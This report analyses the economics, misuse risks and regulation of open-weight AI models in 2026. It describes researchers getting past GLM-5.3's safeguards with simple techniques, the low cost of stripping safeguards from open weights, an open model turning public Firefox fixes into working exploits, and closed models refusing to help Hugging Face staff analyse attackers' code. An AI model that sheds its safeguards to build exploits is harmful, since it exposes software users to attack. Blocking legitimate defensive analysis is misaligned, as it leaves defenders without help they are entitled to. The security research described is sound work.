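A chip company gives up almost no revenue by releasing weights, because it earns little from renting out models. If Nvidia spends $100 million on a model and earns 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, it recovers the money with $143 million of extra sales, less than it sells in a day. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. They tuned many of the models to run well on their own chips.

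Nvidia probably also wants many companies to build and run models. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so a market with only a few giant model developers would leave Nvidia with fewer customers and less power over prices. In September 2026 Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site where most developers find open models.

Alibaba distributes its Qwen models through its cloud service to businesses in markets such as Southeast Asia and Africa, and a customer that adapts a model on that service also has to rent servers from Alibaba. Some customers will take the weights to a cheaper host, but Alibaba can still profit if enough of them stay.

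Releasing weights can also take revenue from rivals that sell closed models, as it did when AT&T and Tinder moved work to open models. A company that is behind can therefore release a free model to limit what the leader charges, even if it earns little from the model.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable chip or cloud business to support their models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that Chinese developers need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users. Publishing weights helps because anyone can test the model. But this motive depends on investors continuing to provide funding and on enough users renting from the developer when other hosts offer the same model. Moonshot tries to protect that income with a licence that requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

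The most capable open base models come largely from companies with some of the weakest commercial reasons to keep releasing them. The risk that releases will stop is greater for companies that build on Kimi than for those that have fine-tuned a small Qwen model.

Governments have other reasons to pay for models. Lambert expects countries to use open models as their first step towards AI they control, because local companies and researchers can build on them. In July 2026, more than 200 signatories, including Reflection, backed a letter presenting open weights as a matter of American leadership. National interest can also discourage release. The Next Web reports that China has been considering limits on foreign access to its best models.

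### If the releases stop

In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and said it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also launched Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as services, but in August 2026 it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which became popular on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model.

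Releasing small models openly while keeping the flagship closed makes commercial sense for Alibaba. The small models bring developers to its cloud, and the flagship is worth more if customers pay to use it there. If Alibaba kept every flagship closed, most people who adapt Qwen would hardly notice, because they use the small models, but a company that needs the strongest possible base would have one fewer developer to choose from. Alibaba has also said that it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, so a later version could be downloadable but no longer free for everyone.

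If one developer stopped releasing models, its users would move to another model family once their old versions became too weak. Users have switched before. Meta's share of new adaptations fell by three-quarters in 18 months, and Qwen took its place. Intercom and C3 AI have moved to new base models while keeping their data and tests.

If all the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, the damage would be greater. Government limits or a shared funding problem could cause this, since either would affect many companies at once. On December 3, the best American open model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one, so users who switched to American models would lose about three months of progress at first. They could lose more later, because some American developers adapt Chinese models and others learn from their published methods.

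Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to struggle for funding, perhaps before the end of the year, and that they would release weaker models three to nine months later. DeepSeek's price rise in August and Alibaba's plan to charge heavy users fit that prediction, but a shortage of chips or confidence in their products could also explain both. Any effect on their models would not be clear before 2027.

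New Western releases have made the supply of base models less dependent on China. 凤凰网 lists models released in autumn by Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.4 million downloads by the end of November, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million. The whole Qwen family had 154 million in February alone, so the new models are still small competitors. They matter more as replacements a company could switch to in an emergency.

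### When the supplier ends the relationship

Customers of closed models depend on the supplier's continued permission to use them. In 2025, Anthropic cut off much of the direct access to Claude that the AI coding tool Windsurf relied on. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic was developing its own coding tool, Claude Code. Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI moved in September 2026 to end its contract with the company. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that other businesses belonging to Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had broken its terms of service. The EU's Data Act gives European customers the right to switch suppliers, but that right protects customers that want to leave, and Cursor had not asked to leave.

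In both cases, a competitor was buying or had bought the customer, so an ordinary company probably faces less risk of losing access altogether. But a supplier can start competing with its customers, as Harvey's suppliers did when they began selling to lawyers themselves.

A customer can also lose access for reasons unrelated to competition. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas use of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. In July, Hugging Face's staff used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because the safety rules of leading closed models blocked analysis of the attackers' code as hacking.

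A company can estimate what protection is worth:

expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off in a year × days needed to switch × loss per day

If a company has a 5% chance each year of being cut off from its supplier's model, switching takes ten days and each day costs $100,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. That would justify regular tests of a second supplier or an open model as a replacement, but not a $5 million training programme, which would need savings or better performance to justify it. If a cut-off could bankrupt the company, however, it would be reasonable to pay more than the expected loss to avoid one.

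Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spent July 2026 arguing that closed models give their providers "immense leverage" over customers, citing Windsurf as one example. Mistral sells open models to businesses that worry about this. Anthropic has reminded investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. That is an effective argument against the claim that open models can replace closed ones, but it doesn't rebut Mensch, because Anthropic has leverage over a customer that can't do without Opus.

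Open weights reduce this dependence for work an open model can do, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded file. But distribution is becoming more concentrated. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, and the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion. Developers can still publish weights on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, so Nvidia has much less control over open models than OpenAI has over its own models.

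### Lambert's forecast

Lambert, who has helped to build the Olmo models, doesn't expect open models to catch up with closed ones everywhere. He predicts in Interconnects that closed models will keep their advantage with people whose requests change constantly, such as office workers using an assistant. Their developers can also learn from how these people use the product. He expects open models to gain a growing share of repetitive work, such as running the same few steps in business software, and that success to attract investment in small, efficient models for particular fields.

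His earlier essay describes a gap in the market for such models. Several companies that build agents had told him they wanted something small, fast and private for routine steps. He thinks that most existing models for fields such as mathematics and biology are still too general, and that few developers know how to train a model well for a task that public benchmarks don't cover. Intercom's and Harvey's results support his claim about demand, since both companies found narrow tasks on which a trained open model was better or much cheaper than the alternatives.

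Lambert's forecast implies many more specialised models, but not necessarily more base models. His example is a single open model with a separate adapter for each skill. A thousand companies could sell different products built this way, all depending on the same pretraining run. He also expects American developers to start regaining users in early 2027, which would change who pays for pretraining more than it would change the number of pretraining runs.

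## What wider access means for misuse and for the law

Falling costs let software companies build on models that others have pretrained, but they also help criminals and hostile governments. A person who wants to break into computers can download the same weights as a start-up, adapt them with the same methods and rent the same servers.

### The time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in computing to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, for the same reason they reach useful ones first. The access effect then brings each capability within reach of people with smaller budgets, including some who would misuse it. Until then, leading developers can test for the danger and warn governments, and defenders can use those developers' models to repair weaknesses before attackers have models as good.

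The length of this period depends on how an attacker gets the capability. Somebody with a small budget might wait years for training to become affordable. But few attackers need to train anything, because a developer may publish comparable weights or a spy may steal them. So

time to prepare = the shortest of the waits for affordable training, published weights and stolen weights

Governments can use the time to control other things an attacker needs. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make instructions for making a pathogen less useful. Developers could also agree to pause work on a dangerous capability, but this works only while few organisations can build it.

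The argument has some weak points. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability until the public is already using the model. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. In biology, a better model may not protect people from misuse of a weaker one, since designing a toxic agent may be easier than finding a cure for it.

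### A test in cybersecurity

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into computers) without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla used the model on its Firefox browser and attributes the rapid improvement in its results to more capable models and to better methods of directing them and filtering their output (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

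The head start lasted about five months, slightly less than the 6 to 7 months by which open models generally trail in cybersecurity. By September, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was also good at building complete exploits. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, but the same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

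According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the model's weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model.

When a software project publishes the code for a security fix, anyone can read it and work out what was wrong, but users stay exposed until they receive the update. Security specialists call this period the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI report that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each version came out. A person could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious web page.

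Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had also spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment. Like a foundation model, the attack therefore has a large fixed cost and a small cost per use. A real attacker might need less preparation, but would be unlikely to succeed after spending only $1,000.

The team spent about another $100,000 trying the same method on Google's Chrome browser, but it failed. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better open models. They also make no claim about whether such models help attackers more than defenders overall.

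Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could turn published fixes into exploits, even for Windows, whose source code is private. But an attacker doesn't need Anthropic's permission to use an open model. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the Epoch AI team blocked its work, although the team had described it as a security exercise.

The study also shows why five months may be less useful than it sounds. After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to write a fix, release it and get users to install it. During that process, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 took at most two days to produce each exploit, so a fix that becomes public early in the week can leave users exposed for several days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Mozilla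 has also repaired a separate flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on, which should make similar attacks harder.

Attackers were interested in open models before GLM-5.3. A security consultant told Axios in June that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the previous version, GLM-5.2, to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The security company Graphistry recommended the same model to defenders.

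There is less evidence of damage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals use open models in serious attacks. To know how much the model mattered, investigators would have to judge whether the attacker could have succeeded without it.

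### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the risk before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

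| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, which was 47.7 points instead of 57.2. Writing exploits probably depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields.

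The filtering does not seem to have hurt ordinary coding much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot did not publish the unfiltered version's score on that test, so the exact effect on useful work is unknown. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account of the cuts frank but notes that it comes from a launch announcement, not a technical report.

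An attacker can also choose another model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so the cuts lowered the best score among these open models by only 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. Filtering would be more effective if all the leading open developers did it, but each may fear losing customers who want a model for legitimate security work.

### Why a release is permanent

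A company that offers a closed model can correct a mistake by blocking a customer, adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people have copies on their own computers, and deleting the original file doesn't remove them. Pilz and colleagues therefore describe the release of weights as irreversible, and would prefer developers to give sensitive weights only to responsible researchers.

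Some of a closed model's protection against misuse comes from the service around it. Separate programs check for dangerous requests, and staff can investigate suspicious accounts. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out these safeguards, and then the only protection left is the tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model.

Further training can change that tendency. Refusals can weaken by accident, just as Qwen3-8B became worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines Lab trained it on internal documents. A company that adapts an open model should therefore test its safeguards again. Someone can also weaken them on purpose, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

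Removing dangerous material from a model's training data should protect against misuse for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because the user then has to supply the missing knowledge. The protection still isn't permanent, since a person with suitable data can train the model further or put the missing information in a prompt.

### The case for open weights

Twenty-five companies and organisations argued against a US government crackdown on open-weight models in a public letter of July 24, 2026, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it, as did Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first 25. The number of signatories later passed 200.

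Three days later Nvidia and its partners, including Microsoft, Cisco, Dell, IBM and Salesforce, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. They argue that open-source software already supports much of the world's cybersecurity, and that defenders who rely on one closed supplier are in trouble if it fails or refuses to help (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*).

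Nvidia's example was the break-in at Hugging Face. After closed models refused to help, staff used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and stopped the attack. This is good evidence that open weights can be useful in an emergency. However, closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. The disagreement is partly about whether a small hospital or an unpaid software maintainer could get approval, and how quickly.

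Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internals, repeat its developer's tests and train it further to see what it might do if misused. Pilz and colleagues accept this benefit but think researchers could get much of it through controlled access. However, the developer decides who gets such access and has little reason to give it to its harshest critics.

The third argument is that if governments allowed only closed frontier models, a few companies would have the power to decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose. Companies such as Cursor and Windsurf have already had trouble with suppliers that became competitors. Restrictions on open models would leave such customers with fewer alternatives.

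Companies on both sides of the debate over restricting open models have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many organisations run models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain customers if open models became illegal or hard to get. The case for restriction is stronger for some capabilities than for others. A release that gives attackers little beyond what they already have does little harm and may help many defenders. If a capability strongly favours attackers, as some in biology may, even a few months' delay could be very valuable.

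### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers want strict rules for the most dangerous models without burdening every small developer. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly before it exists, so the European Union and California use training compute as a proxy. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and large amounts of it are expensive.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10²³ operations, for a model that can generate text, speech, images or video | The model usually counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it |
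| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a frontier model |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing one.

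California requires developers of frontier models to publish information about each new one and to report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Few of the companies and groups in this report would come near either limit. At the price and efficiency of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $18 million and 10²⁶ about $180 million. Apertus, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest well-documented training run over the internet all stayed below 10²⁵.

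A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability. The table shows how long it would take for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today to need only 10²⁵, at three of the rates of improvement researchers have estimated.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
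| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |

Distillation speeds this up. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 already fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, because training them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company's duties still apply to any model that exceeds that limit.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many developers. If chips keep getting 1.4 times cheaper per operation each year, the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations will fall from $18 million to about $3.3 million in five years. Many more organisations could then exceed the threshold with models that are ordinary for their time. Keeping or lowering the threshold would therefore regulate more small developers, while raising it would exempt more capable models.

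Both laws allow for updates. The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027. Regulators could also rely more on direct tests of capability. CAISI already runs such tests, but they come after training, and a developer may not have tried hard enough to draw out everything a model can do.

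Pilz and colleagues still see value in watching the largest computing clusters, because the most capable models are likely to come from them. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and report suspicious training runs. This monitoring becomes less useful as a capability gets cheaper, and it would miss a run that many people carry out on scattered computers. Governments then have to rely more on defence.

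### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Most companies that build on open weights train far less than any of these thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, however, a company that changes a general-purpose model can become its legal provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a simple test. The company usually becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

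DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a third of that is 1.1 × 10²⁴. The model activates 37 billion parameters, so each token of further training takes about 6 × 37 billion operations. Suppose three companies change the model in different ways:

| Modification | Operations | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | less than 0.0001% | No |
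| Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.4% | No |
| Continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 34% | Yes |

At DeepSeek's efficiency and price, the third company would spend about $1.8 million on the final run. Most real projects use much less compute. The 200 billion tokens in the second row match what Thomson Reuters used for its legal model, and SEA-LION's adaptation of Llama used roughly 1% of the GPU-hours Meta spent on the original. Companies that do a lot of reinforcement learning are more likely to cross the threshold, especially if they start from a small model.

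The calculation is harder if the original developer keeps its compute secret. A company that can't reasonably estimate the figure should compare its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk but only 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models, and the second company in the table would exceed the lower figure. Public training details can therefore save a base model's users some legal work as well as some experiments.

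A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for what it changed. For example, it must document the modification and the new training data, but it does not have to reconstruct the original developer's work. If the original model poses systemic risk, the stricter duties apply as well.

The guidelines cover two other cases that matter to small builders. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, though this depends on how the members organise the work. A group such as Project Tapestry would benefit from settling who the provider is before it releases a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that still puts the model into a product there becomes the model's provider, even if it did no training.

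The one-third rule is easy to apply but doesn't measure risk. A few thousand dollars of training can remove a model's safeguards, while reaching the threshold for DeepSeek-V3, a third of its original training compute, costs hundreds of times as much. Someone who makes a model more dangerous may therefore never count as its provider under the Act, while a company that spends months training it on Finnish law might. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model for an attack. The rule is also just the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts could decide differently.

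### What open-source developers don't have to do

The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. It also requires free access and a licence that doesn't restrict who may use the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't meet this requirement, because large hosts must sign a separate agreement. A university group that publishes a small model under Apache 2.0 should qualify.

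These rules favour cooperative groups more than companies. A group that gives its weights away has fewer duties, but one that keeps them for paying members has the same duties as any commercial developer. A company that only fine-tunes an open model usually isn't the provider of a general-purpose model, but its product, such as a tool for selecting job applicants, may give it other duties under the AI Act.

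### The American dispute over Chinese weights

In the United States, the argument in 2026 was mostly about where open models come from. President Trump signed an order in June that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies a plan for the tests. Xinhua (2026), citing American media, reported that under the plan companies voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that American open-weight models are left out for now. The government could include open models later if they become much more capable.

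This is a surprising choice if misuse is the main concern, since a developer can repair a closed model after release but not an open one. It makes more sense as an attempt to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. A bill with a similar aim advanced in Congress in September. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

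*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban or responded to the distillation complaints by placing Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Some people had expected it to go that far and list them. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons. American companies were also making distillation harder. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, since such edits could be used to extract the model's reasoning.

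On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) covers where the models come from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, supplied information. The chairs found that American businesses use the models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

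The chairs compare these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American telephone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warn that AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product without saying where it came from.

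The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a radio on a tower means buying and installing a new one, whereas a company can download another model. Many users of open models have already switched once, from Meta's to Alibaba's. But a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has, so the chairs' strongest proposal is probably an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

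Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. Besides the bill of materials, they include:

- a national programme to build American open-weight models
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The chairs did not propose to bar all American companies from using Chinese weights, and their report has no legal force. Still, a federal contractor that builds on Kimi or Qwen would be wise to test a replacement. The chairs admit that the United States has no open model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so the replacement would be somewhat weaker or more expensive.

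In November, the US government issued rules to limit remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. The rules fit Khawam's (2026) view in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Limits on chips can slow the training of future models but can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

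The proposed ban on Chinese models would address the risks that American agencies depend on a foreign supplier and that a model contains hidden behaviour. It would do little about hacking, since criminals can ignore purchasing rules. A new American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 could add to that problem, because attackers could download it too and the August plan would not require its developer to submit it for testing before release.
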